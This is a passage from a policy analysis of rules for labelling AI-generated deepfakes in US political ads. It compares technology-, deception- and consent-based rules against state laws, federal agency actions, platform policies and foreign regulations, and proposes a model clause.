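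Almost every ad now involves some AI. In *Federal Testimony*, Chilson (2023), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate committee how an imaginary campaign makes an ad. The team drafts the script with ChatGPT, shoots on cameras that process each picture with algorithms, removes traffic noise, replaces power lines with blue sky, and dubs the actors into Hindi. Chilson concluded that a rule based on the technology used could put a notice on every ad, which would be useless to viewers. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out that the FCC's announcement would be the same for an AI-generated jingle and a deepfake of an opponent, and asked for announcements that explain which parts of an ad AI created or altered.

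A deception rule targets the harm directly. The FTC already applies one to commercial advertising, where an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. This standard applies whatever tool is used, so a political version would cover genuine footage edited to reverse its meaning. But somebody would have to decide what a reasonable viewer would think, often in the last days of a campaign. Chilson admired the standard's neutrality but thought it would be unconstitutional for political ads.

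Chilson also criticised a 2023 Senate bill that would have covered AI-altered material if it gave a reasonable person "a fundamentally different understanding or impression" from the original. He objected that an ad can change an impression and still be true.

Consent is easier to establish than intent because the sponsor can document it before the ad airs. Commercial advertisers already do this. *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026) describes how agencies get permission from every identifiable person in an ad, using signed releases for models and endorsement agreements for celebrities. The American actors' union's 2025 contract for commercials also requires producers to get a performer's written consent before they create or use a digital replica of that performer.

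A consent rule also exempts routine editing. In Chilson's imaginary ad, the campaign could remove the power lines without adding a label. The actors took the job willingly, so the Hindi dubbing would need no label either, as long as their agreements covered it.

Consent is an imperfect proxy for honesty, because people can agree to appear in a misleading scene or object to a harmless joke.

### Ten ads under three rules

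The table compares the three rules, treating every item as a paid ad. "Open" means that the published wording of Etzioni's rule does not settle the question.

| Ad | Technology rule | Deception rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Talarico reads his real posts | Label | Arguable: the posts are real, the asides invented | Label |
| Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and preaches | Label | Probably a label, because the speech mixes real and altered quotes | Label |
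| Mike Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton | Label | Label if viewers would believe the hug | Label; open if only one of them agreed |
| Spencer Pratt's comic-book ad | Label | No label | Open: is a caricature of a rival "the person shown"? |
| A candidate's own cloned voice speaks another language | Label | Depends on whether viewers would think she speaks it | No label |
| AI enlarges a crowd in which nobody is identifiable | Label | Label | No label |
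| An actor or impressionist plays an opponent, without AI | No label | Label if viewers would take the actor for the opponent | Open; no label if the rule covers only AI |
| A hand-drawn cartoon of an opponent | No label | No label | Open; no label if the rule covers only AI |
| Genuine footage, cut to mislead | No label, unless the editing software used AI | Label | Open; no label if the rule covers only AI |
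| AI recreates a dead politician | Label | Label if viewers would take the footage as genuine | Open: the dead cannot agree |

The rules differ most on ads that flatter the sponsor's own candidate and on deceptive ads made without AI, and least on lifelike attack ads, the kind that prompted Etzioni's proposal.

"The person shown" is singular, but Mazzei's ad shows Mazzei, Clinton and an AI-generated Donald Trump. If one person's agreement were enough, a sponsor could avoid the label by adding a friendly politician to the scene. The duty to label should therefore apply unless everyone depicted has agreed.

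The word "shown" also suggests a picture, so the rule might not cover a radio ad that uses a cloned voice. Such an ad can make a candidate seem to say things they never said, just as a video can. Etzioni has worried about fake audio since at least 2024, so he probably didn't mean to leave it out.

Courts have already ruled on imitation in commercial ads. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Ford and its advertising agency had appropriated Bette Midler's identity by hiring a backup singer to imitate her voice, and a jury later awarded her $400,000. Four years later the same court let Vanna White, a game show host, sue Samsung over an ad that showed a robot in a blonde wig beside a letter board. One judge, Alex Kozinski, warned that the right to control one's identity had grown too broad. A rule for political ads that used the same idea of identity could cover every comedian who impersonates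 a president. Limiting the rule to computer-made likenesses would avoid that.

A dead politician's heirs might be able to consent to an ad on his behalf, but state laws differ on how long rights to a person's likeness last. Rijo gives the terms as 20 years after death in Virginia, 70 in California and 100 in Oklahoma, and they could last indefinitely in Tennessee. If a consent rule used those terms, an ad with an AI-generated Ronald Reagan, who died in 2004, would need consent in California until 2074 but would have needed none in Virginia since 2024. Heirs' permission also does little for voters, because the heirs can't know whether Reagan would have endorsed the candidate.

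### Harmless ads with labels and deceptive ads without them

A consent rule would cover a lot of obvious satire. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes an ad in which Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as his successor. Hardly anyone would mistake this for news footage, but the ad would need a label unless both men had agreed to it.

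A label restricts a satirist much less than a ban, though some sponsors object even to labels. OPB's *First Look* (2026) reported that Oregon election officials were investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who had run for Congress, under a 2024 state law that requires campaigns to label AI-generated ads. His ads were over the top, and he argues that the state is censoring him. He could have shown the same ads with a notice, so "censoring" is a strong word. Still, a notice can spoil a joke, and labels on ads that fool nobody add to label fatigue.

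One remedy is to exempt satire, but sponsors would then have a reason to call every ad satire. Ken Paxton's campaign and New York's Republican candidate for governor have already called some of their ads satire. Someone would have to decide which ads were satire, which is close to deciding which ones mislead. A narrower remedy is to cover only realistic depictions, which would exempt a caricature but not Newsom's machine if his face and voice were lifelike.

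The opposite error is more serious, because the rule would miss some deceptive ads entirely. Suppose a governor's campaign uses AI to show her carrying a child through floodwater on a night she spent at a fundraiser. She agreed to the depiction, so the ad needs no label. Or suppose a group invents a nurse who blames an opponent for closing her hospital. The nurse doesn't exist, so the group needs nobody's consent to depict her. The same goes for fake riots, fake queues at polling stations and enlarged crowds.

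These gaps affected few of the known ads of 2026, in which sponsors used AI mostly against opponents. However, if the rule requires a label for a fake opponent but not for a fake victim of the opponent's policies, some sponsors will switch to fake victims. A consent rule could therefore work less well after an election cycle or two than a test on past ads would suggest.

### Where consent rules come from

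The idea that people control the use of their own faces is more than a century old in American law. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait had appeared without her permission on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour. After a public backlash, the state in 1903 banned the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising or trade without written consent. In 1953 a federal appeals court ruled that baseball players could grant exclusive licences to use their photographs, which Judge Jerome Frank called a "right of publicity". By 2020, 35 states recognised this right, according to a study that Rijo cites.

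The right of publicity mainly concerns commerce. A plaintiff typically has to show that someone used his or her identity, without consent, for commercial advantage. An attack ad doesn't sell anything, and California's statute explicitly exempts uses in connection with "any political campaign" from its consent requirement. The exemption makes sense because politicians could block criticism if they could forbid any use of their faces. Etzioni's rule gives them no such veto, so this reason for exempting political ads applies less to it.

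The US has no federal right to one's voice and likeness, and protection against AI-generated fakes depends partly on state law, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman (2026). The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would give individuals a federal intellectual property right to their voice and visual likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It would penalise people who distribute unauthorised deepfakes, and platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove them. A platform could owe as much as $750,000 per work.

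The bill would probably do little about attack ads. Its exclusions include news reporting, parody and criticism, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and nearly every attack ad criticizes someone. A court might still rule that inventing a quotation is not criticism, but the target would have to sue to get that ruling.

The bill's timetable is also too slow for elections. Someone who thinks a platform has removed a video by mistake can file a counter-notice, and the platform restores the video if the complainant doesn't sue within 14 days. If a platform had wrongly removed a political video on 25 October 2026, it might not have restored it until after the vote on 3 November. If the video had been labelled instead, viewers could have watched it throughout.

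The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although senators from both parties raised concerns about free speech. It went onto the Senate's calendar six days later, according to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*. On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

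In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a similar right for everyone, as an amendment to the country's Copyright Act. Under the draft, nobody could publish a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. The draft exempted satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation was misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. This limit on the exemption is a form of deception test. It would deal with sponsors who call any fake satire, but it would require judging an ad's content, which a pure consent rule avoids.

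### Objections to a consent trigger

A consent rule that mentions AI in order to exclude genuine footage must define AI, which is difficult. The Institute for Free Speech's *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* called the key definitions in the FCC's proposal "overly broad and impermissibly vague". A drafter can avoid most of this problem by describing the result instead of the tool. The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" that is readily identifiable as a particular person. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman note that the definition also covers a real performance if someone has materially altered its "fundamental character". Removing traffic noise from an opponent's speech would not count, but replacing a word might, so some borderline cases remain.

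A rule that describes the result rather than the tool also partly answers Chilson's complaint about the 2023 bill. He asked why, if altered footage of candidates is the problem, Congress should restrict only AI and leave costly hand-editing alone. He called the bill an "incumbent protection act" because cheap AI tools help new candidates with small teams and little money. A rule for all computer-made likenesses would treat a skilled editor's composite and a chatbot's picture the same way. The label costs almost nothing to add, though viewers might trust a challenger who uses it somewhat less.

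Another objection is that Etzioni could simply propose a label for every deepfake of an opponent, since opponents hardly ever agree to appear in attack ads. But that rule would need a definition of "opponent", and the consent test does not. The test also requires a label when the person depicted has the most reason to complain and the sponsor has the least reason to be candid.

A harder objection is that a labelling rule may in effect permit fakes. A sponsor that adds the required label can say it followed the rules, while the fake may go on hurting its target. The label might even help the sponsor in court, because a defamation claim generally depends on viewers taking the ad as a statement of fact, and the sponsor could cite the label as a warning against doing so. The best reply is that most sponsors hardly need permission. Federal law did not yet regulate such ads in June 2026, although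 many states did, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert. Where a fake is already legal, a label makes the sponsor admit that the ad is fake and takes nothing away from the target. Where a state bans the fake, a weaker federal rule that overrode the ban would leave the target worse off, so a national rule should leave stronger state laws in place.

The words "or doesn't air" create a different risk, that stations may refuse lawful ads. In the debate on the NO FAKES Act, the technology trade group NetChoice argued that heavy penalties would lead platforms to remove lawful content. In *Tell Congress*, an appeal from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) called the bill another layer of internet censorship. Stations could become just as cautious if they were liable for every missing label, since they seldom know who agreed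 to what. The bill itself offers one answer. It makes a platform that hosts a replica liable if it knows that the person did not authorise it, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. A similar standard for stations would leave the main duty with the sponsor, which knows what was agreed.

### Rival designs

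The advertising industry has a broader plan, which Divya Sridhar argued for in *The AI Election Ad Surge*. Companies could follow a common baseline in every state, built on the Digital Advertising Alliance's principles for political ads. The baseline covers the sponsor's identity, an accessible notice, disclosure of material facts, provenance (a record of where the media came from), durable records and accountability. A purple icon on the ad would lead viewers to information about the sponsor. BBB National Programs, a self-regulatory body, would monitor compliance and could refer cases to government agencies.

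The baseline is meant to work alongside the law, and it addresses a problem that Etzioni's one-sentence rule doesn't. Sridhar warned that data about an ad's sponsor and origin can be lost as the ad passes between campaigns, agencies, AI companies and publishers, and a record of consent could be lost the same way. But sponsors can work out from Etzioni's rule whether a fake hug needs a label, which the term "material disclosure" leaves unclear. The icon is also a poor substitute for words on the screen, because viewers who don't tap it won't learn that the hug is fake.

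Google's policy for election ads is a closer alternative to a consent rule. As Chilson quoted it in 2023, advertisers must disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events", with exemptions for edits that don't matter to the ad's claims. The policy would cover the flood rescue, the invented nurse and the enlarged crowd, which a consent rule misses. But it would probably also require a label on the candidate's translated speech, and someone has to decide which edits matter.

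### A model clause

The clause below shows how a drafter could fill the gaps in the one-sentence rule. It is an illustration and not Etzioni's text.

A consent rule would cover paid political ads that contain a realistic, computer-made or computer-altered picture, video or voice of an identifiable person, living or dead, who seems to say, do or be part of something that did not happen. The sponsor would have to label the ad unless every person depicted this way had agreed in writing, before the ad ran, to a described depiction. Nobody could agree on behalf of a person who has died. The label would have to state in plain words what did not happen and stay readable for as long as the depiction is on screen. In an ad without pictures, a speaker would have to read it aloud. The sponsor would have to keep each agreement for two years, and a label would not in itself be a defence to a claim of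 defamation or fraud.

The requirement that an agreement describe the depiction comes from the NO FAKES Act, which requires a licence to be in writing and to set out the intended uses. Without this requirement, a sponsor could rely on an old photo release from a volunteer who has since joined the other side. The clause goes further than Etzioni's proposal by replacing "AI" with "computer-made", so it would also cover a composite that an editor made by hand in Photoshop. It would not cover impressionists, hand-drawn cartoons, or clips that an editor only cut short, even if the cut is misleading.

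The ad showing the governor in a flood rescue that never happened would still run without a label. A drafter could cover it by extending the rule to realistic depictions of events that did not happen, regardless of who appears in them. The rule would then no longer depend on consent alone, and sponsors would need to know whether an AI-generated factory behind a candidate counts as an event or as scenery.

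## What do election laws and ad platforms already require?

Federal law requires political ads to disclose who paid for them, but not whether the pictures are real. Most states have passed laws that require labels on deepfakes or ban some deepfakes, and a few of those laws depend on consent.

### "Paid for by" and "I approved this message"

Under the Federal Election Campaign Act, a political committee must state in its public ads who paid for them. Anyone else who pays for an ad urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate must do the same. If no candidate authorised the ad, the notice must make that clear and give the sponsor's address, phone number or website. These rules apply to paid online ads as well as television, radio and print.

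Congress added the "stand by your ad" requirement in 2002. Federal candidates must say in their radio and television ads that they approved them. On television, the candidate must say this on camera or over a large image of themselves, and a written version must stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the screen's height. In an outside group's ad, a representative must say that the group "is responsible for the content of this advertising". A candidate who attacks an opponent without the approval statement can lose the discounted rate that stations must otherwise offer candidates shortly before an election.

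The R Street Institute, a think tank, called AI disclosure "a familiar concept" because campaign ads already carry notices. The comparison is fair on cost and format, but the existing notices identify who is responsible for an ad. Ken Paxton appeared at the end of the ad "King James" to say he approved it, but viewers were not told that James Talarico never preached the sermon in it.

### What federal agencies have done

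No federal rule requires a sponsor to label AI in a political ad. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, considered the issue after Public Citizen petitioned it in 2023. In an essay for Harvard's Ash Center, Schneier and Sanders wrote that the question was whether a candidate's deepfakes were fraud or legitimate electioneering. They thought the law probably allowed a realistic AI picture of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, similar to the 2026 ad of Mike Mazzei hugging Hillary Clinton.

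In September 2024 the FEC declined to write new rules. Instead, it interpreted an existing ban as applying whatever technology a candidate uses. Under that ban, a candidate may not fraudulently pose as speaking for an opponent or another party in a way that damages them. The ban covers few of the fakes of 2026. It binds only candidates and their staff, so it does not cover an attack ad from an independent PAC such as Citizens for Sanity. Paxton was a candidate, but his approval message makes it hard to argue that he was posing as Talarico's spokesman.

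The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered a labelling rule but never adopted it. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, proposed the rule in May 2024, according to The Desk's *FCC chair proposes AI disclosure rule for political ads on TV, radio* (2024), and the agency published a formal version that July. TV and radio stations would have had to ask each buyer whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if so, disclose that on air and in their public files. The proposal did not cover online ads. Brendan Carr, who had voted against it, became chair in January 2025.

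In October 2026 the FCC was considering looser rules for political robocalls. Federal law bans most automated calls to cellphones unless the recipient has consented. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked for a waiver that would let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices without that consent. The waiver would include call limits and a way to opt out, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

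The Club for Growth argued that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that it could weaken a major deterrent, since the FCC has used the law to impose large fines for deceptive political calls. Some state and federal laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply. The petition was still pending on 20 October, so any later approval could have affected at most the last two weeks of the campaign.

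The consent at issue there is that of the person who answers the phone, regardless of whether the person whose voice the caller cloned has agreed. A Louisiana law from May 2026 requires campaign calls that use AI to reproduce a public figure's voice to disclose it at the start, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). The state's ethics board can fine a caller up to $2,500 the first time and up to $5,000 after that.

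### Congress and the states

Congress has considered two bills on AI-made election media. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made media about federal candidates and let the candidate shown sue. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a notice in ads substantially generated by AI. Neither bill's rules depend on consent. A Senate committee approved both bills in May 2024, but neither became law.

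Axios reported in 2026 that Democrats were considering a crackdown on AI in election ads for 2027. The Republicans' heavy losses in November make such a bill more likely to pass. It would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature.

The states' laws are vulnerable to federal action. In 2025 the House's main budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI models. Public Citizen (2025) warned in *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that Congress was threatening to undo the states' work on election deepfakes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Annual Report* (2025). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order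 cannot repeal a state law, so the election rules stay in force unless Congress overrides or a court blocks them.

The wording of a state law could decide whether it survives a future moratorium. One amendment to the 2025 bill, which its backers withdrew, would have exempted generally applicable laws. A statute that covers only AI would have trouble qualifying for such an exemption, while one that covers every kind of digital fake would have a better claim.

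State label laws may also conflict with an older federal law, the Federal Election Campaign Act. It overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office", but it is unsettled whether that prevents states from requiring AI labels in races for Congress. Louisiana avoided the problem by leaving federal candidates out of the label law it passed in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association. A sponsor could therefore run an unlabelled deepfake of a Senate candidate there without breaking that law, although some of the year's best-known fakes appeared in Senate races.

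### How many states have a law

Five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024. By June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31. Of those, 28 require a label, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes even if they are labeled.

Public Citizen's *Tracker*, updated on 21 October 2026, lists enacted laws in 33 states. But the Massachusetts law expired in February 2025 and a court struck down Hawaii's, which also leaves 31. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* gives the same total but includes Oregon among the bans, probably by mistake, since Oregon allows deepfakes that carry a notice.

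The other 19 states have nothing comparable. Higginbotham (2026) reports in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that AI ads ran in the Kansas Senate race and a Missouri House race, and that neither state required a label. Missouri's Senate passed a bill in May 2026, but it failed the same month.

Many state laws apply only shortly before an election. The most common window is 90 days, while Colorado's runs for 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. A short window limits the burden on speech but misses a lot of advertising. Of the roughly $187 million that sponsors spent on known AI ads in the 2026 cycle, they had spent nearly $80 million by 4 September, 60 days before the general election. (Some of that money would have fallen within the windows before primaries.)

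### Five states in detail

The table compares six laws in five states. California has two rows because one law requires labelling by political committees and another bans deceptive media.

| Law | What it covers | When it applies | Effect of a label | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Deceptive video of a real person, made to hurt a candidate or sway an election | Last 30 days | No exemption | Criminal: up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
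| Oregon, 2024 | Believable fake of a real person in a campaign communication | All year | Makes the ad legal | State goes to court: fine of up to $10,000 |
| Washington, 2023 | Realistic fake of a candidate | Last 60 days | Defence to a lawsuit | Candidate sues for an injunction or damages |
| New York, 2024 | Realistic fake in a political communication | All year | Makes the ad legal | Candidate seeks an injunction and legal costs |
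| California, committees, 2024 | AI-made or AI-altered media that would mislead a reasonable person | All year | Required | State regulator: up to $5,000 per violation |
| California, AB 502, 2026 | Realistic digital fake that matters to voters' decisions | Last 30 days | Exempts satire and candidates' depictions of themselves | Person shown, candidates, committees or election officials sue |

Texas wrote its ban on deepfake election videos before today's video generators existed. An offender must both create the video and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, so the ban does not cover a group that only buys airtime for somebody else's fake. The law applies only to video, so it does not cover a cloned voice on the radio. A label does not exempt the ad, but it would help the maker argue that they did not intend to deceive.

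The Texas window before the 2026 general election opened on 4 October, so it covered neither the Republican committee's Talarico deepfake, released in March, nor Paxton's "King James", released in September. The Texas House passed a labelling bill in April 2025, but it failed that June.

Washington State leaves enforcement to the candidate, who can sue the sponsor but must prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. The ad's label must read "This video has been manipulated", or "image" or "audio" as appropriate. In a video, it must stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. New York uses the same wording and exempts satire. Both states require the word "manipulated", which lowered belief in a misleading image about twice as much as "AI-Generated" did in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

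California requires political committees to put a different notice on their ads, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 84514*. The requirement covers two cases, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill: media that AI created entirely and that would falsely appear authentic, and media that AI altered enough to give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) can fine a committee up to $5,000 for each violation, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. A $5,000 fine is 1 percent of the cost for a campaign that spends $500,000 showing an ad.

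AB 502, which California's governor signed on 19 September 2026, rewrote a 2024 law that a federal court had largely blocked. It took effect immediately to cover the November election. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 502* shortens the covered period before an election from 120 days to 30 and requires "malice", meaning that the distributor knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the truth. It excludes small changes, such as adjusting brightness or removing background noise.

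An ordinary label exempts only candidates who depict themselves. A deepfake of an opponent is illegal during the 30 days unless a reasonable person would recognise it as satire, or it carries the words "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". Read literally, the law would let a sponsor escape the ban by adding that sentence to a fake that is not satirical, though a court might well reject that reading.

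AB 502 treats candidates who use AI to depict themselves in the opposite way from Etzioni's rule. Under AB 502, a candidate who uses AI to put herself at the scene of a flood would need a label if the scene looked authentic and mattered to voters.

AB 502 also requires a video to show the label from beginning to end, in plain Arial type at least 4 percent of the display's height or width, whichever is smaller. The written federal "stand by your ad" notice has the same minimum size on a widescreen television, but it has to stay up for only four seconds. For audio ads, AB 502 requires a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in between.

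AB 502 took away the right of people who receive a deceptive ad to sue over it. Courts must give priority to a request for an injunction, and the plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. In a suit for damages, the court awards legal fees to whichever side wins, so a plaintiff who loses has to pay the other side's fees. A plaintiff who seeks only an injunction does not face that risk. A station that runs a paid ad is exempt if it gave the buyer its own rules that match the law's, or if federal law requires it to carry the ad.

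### State laws that use consent

None of the laws in the table depends on consent, but laws in at least two other states do. Indiana's 2024 law requires a disclaimer on fabricated media if the person depicted did not consent, the depiction is materially inaccurate and a reasonable person could not tell it was altered, according to a summary by the Montana Legislature. This is the closest American law to Etzioni's proposal, but it applies only to deceptive media, so an obvious caricature needs no label even if its target objects.

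A 2023 Minnesota law prohibits publishing a deepfake in the 90 days before an election if the person depicted did not consent and the publisher intends to harm a candidate, according to the Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024). A first violation carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second within five years carries up to five years and $10,000. Etzioni's rule would allow the same deepfake if it were labeled.

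A third state law, from October 2024, allows altered media if it carries a clear disclosure or the candidate has consented, according to the political consultants' association AAPC (2024). This is apparently Delaware's law, since Public Citizen lists no other state law from that month. So lawmakers have already found consent workable as a legal test, but there is little public record of how courts apply it to a disputed ad.

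Maryland's ban, in force since June 2026, shows how much harder it can be to prove intent. A prosecutor must show that someone knowingly or recklessly used a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote. The prosecutor must also show actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. The law does not define harm, so misleading voters about a candidate may not be enough. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, but a sponsor may have little reason to expect a conviction.

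### Enforcement so far

Oregon provides the clearest test. Its labelling law took effect before the 2024 election, but officials had no occasion to apply it until 2026, according to *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026). In May, Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate from another district, asked the state to investigate videos that Jonathan Lockwood posted during his Republican primary campaign for Congress.

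Two videos depicting Representative Janelle Bynum had no AI label. One shows her handing a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In the other, Bynum has claws and Governor Tina Kotek's eyes glow red as the two menace terrified children in what looks like a Satanic ritual. The second video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July.

Oregon's law covers "a depiction that a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" in events that did not occur. Lockwood denied breaking it and pointed to its exemption for satire. He has a good argument, because the scenes are hard to mistake for real ones and commenters quickly identified them as AI. The case was still under investigation in July.

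Oregon was also investigating whether a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission had used AI-generated images of herself without a label. A consent rule could easily lead to opposite results in the two cases. Lockwood would have to label his videos if they were paid ads, since neither politician agreed to appear in them. The county candidate would not have to label her images, however realistic they were.

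Experts on a panel held by California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) concluded that there is no perfect way to detect AI in campaign ads, and that full enforcement would need a combination of technology, human investigation and legislation, according to the FPPC. This has led the commission towards record-keeping. According to an FPPC notice, draft rules would require committees to keep a copy of each ad and of any authentic picture, sound or video they used to generate it. An investigator could then compare the two instead of relying on a detector. Under the draft, AI help with grammar or spelling would not by itself require the label. In August 2026 the commission's lawyers proposed adopting the regulation in Bainbridge and Norton (2026), *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*.

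Hermani (2026) reports in *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* that Michigan has faced similar questions, with AI ads that included a candidate fist fight and a possible tractor attack. Some laws may not last long enough for officials to build an enforcement record. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a judge found Montana's label law probably unconstitutional.

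Oklahoma had no AI label law when the Mazzei ad ran there, and three bills on election deepfakes failed in its legislature in May 2026. The state's Ethics Commission may act instead. Ramos (2026) reports in *Oklahoma Ethics Commission inches toward disclosure rules around AI political messaging* that commissioners discussed how they would probably write disclosure rules at their 10 September meeting, and that the director raised constitutional questions.

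### What the platforms require

A platform can apply one rule in every state, including those with no law on AI political ads. Google's 2023 rule for synthetic content in election ads calls for a "clear and conspicuous" notice, such as "This image does not depict real events", The Verge reported. In 2024 Google began generating the notice itself when an advertiser declares that an ad contains altered content, Roth reports in *Google will now generate disclosures for political ads that use AI*. The system still relies on advertisers to be honest. The same policy covers election ads on YouTube, which separately asks uploaders of ordinary videos to disclose realistic synthetic scenes.

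On 11 November 2026, eight days after the midterms, Google clarified that a different policy bars ads from using AI to impersonate public figures, even if the ads carry an AI label, according to *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026). Google suspends offenders without warning as soon as it detects a violation. Its definition of public figures includes government officials, so a strict reading would ban many deepfake attack ads.

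That reading is probably wrong. The notice does not mention election ads, and Google's published examples are fake endorsements of investments, a weight-loss product and a get-rich-quick scheme. Google introduced the policy in 2024 to target advertisers who impersonate someone to get people's money or personal information. Banning all labelled deepfakes of politicians would also contradict much of the election policy, which allows them. A fundraising ad with a fake endorsement from a senator is a harder case. Google's notice does not cover cases where the public figure has given permission, and it has no exception for parody.

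Since January 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required political advertisers to declare when an ad uses realistic digital media to show a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The rule also covers realistic people who do not exist and realistic events that never happened, including the invented nurse and the faked flood rescue that a consent rule would not cover. Meta adds a notice to the ad and records it in its public ad library.

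X lifted its ban on political ads in the United States in 2023. Its general rules prohibit deceptively altered media that is likely to cause harm, so the company must judge each case rather than check for a label. TikTok does not accept paid political ads, but campaigns can post videos there for free, and its rules require creators to label realistic AI content. A rule for paid ads could leave out much of the year's material, such as the videos Lockwood posted to his own campaign account.

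### Europe, India and South Korea

The European Union has separate rules for labeling political ads and disclosing AI-made content. Since October 2025, its rules on political advertising have required each ad to be labeled as political and name its sponsor, with further details on spending and targeting. Google and Meta responded by withdrawing political ads from the EU. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act, a broader law, requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, even if the person depicted consented. Evident satire needs only a lighter disclosure that does not spoil the enjoyment of the work.

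India comes closer to Etzioni's idea. In October 2025, its Election Commission told parties and candidates to label AI-generated campaign material, with a notice covering at least 10 percent of the visible area or the first 10 percent of an audio clip. The label is required even if the person depicted consented. The commission also told them not to misrepresent anyone's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way likely to deceive voters. Parties must remove offending posts within three hours of learning about them.

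South Korea has the strictest of these rules. Since January 2024, it has banned the use, in the 90 days before an election, of campaign deepfakes that are hard to tell from reality. Violators face up to seven years in prison. Before the 90-day period begins, campaigns may use such deepfakes if they label them. The ban applies even when the person depicted consents, so candidates cannot campaign with lifelike AI doubles of themselves.

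### What Etzioni's rule would add

As a federal statute, the rule would cover the 19 states without a law and would settle whether the duty applies to races for Congress. It would also apply all year, so a sponsor could not avoid it by releasing a deepfake in September, as Paxton did in Texas. Because the rule would not require proof of malice or intent to deceive, a target could show a violation in days by pointing to an AI depiction, a missing label and the lack of an agreement.

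Etzioni's rule would differ from Indiana's law mainly by dropping the test of whether a reasonable person could spot the fake. That would make cases like Lockwood's easier to decide, but it would also require labels on a good deal of satire that doesn't need them in most states.

The rule's "or doesn't air" goes further than the state laws, which mostly punish the sponsor or allow a lawsuit after people have seen the ad. Platforms already refuse some ads before they run, but they depend on what advertisers declare. A station would also have to rely on the sponsor's word unless sponsors had to submit their consent forms with the ad. The advertising industry already has registries that could store the forms. BBB National Programs' *Before the Ad Runs* describes registries that keep copies of political ads and record who paid for them, what they cost and whom they targeted.

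The rule's effect on the ads of 2026 would depend on details missing from its one sentence. It would have required a label on the Mazzei ad. But the Republican committee's Talarico video already carried the words "AI GENERATED", so it arguably would have complied as it was. To change that video, a consent rule would need something like California's requirements on the label's size and how long it stays on screen.

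## Could such a rule stand under the First Amendment and broadcast law?

The size of a label affects whether a court upholds the law requiring it. In 2025 a federal judge ruled against California's 2024 deepfake law partly because the label it required would often have filled the screen. AB 502, which replaced that law, requires much smaller letters.

The First Amendment limits both parts of Etzioni's rule. Requiring a label on an ad is compelled speech, because the government makes the sponsor say something it would rather leave out. Keeping an unlabelled ad off the air restricts speech, and if the government blocks the ad before anyone has seen it, that is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid. The amendment binds only the government, so a platform or station that chooses to refuse an ad does not violate it.

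### The tests and the leading cases

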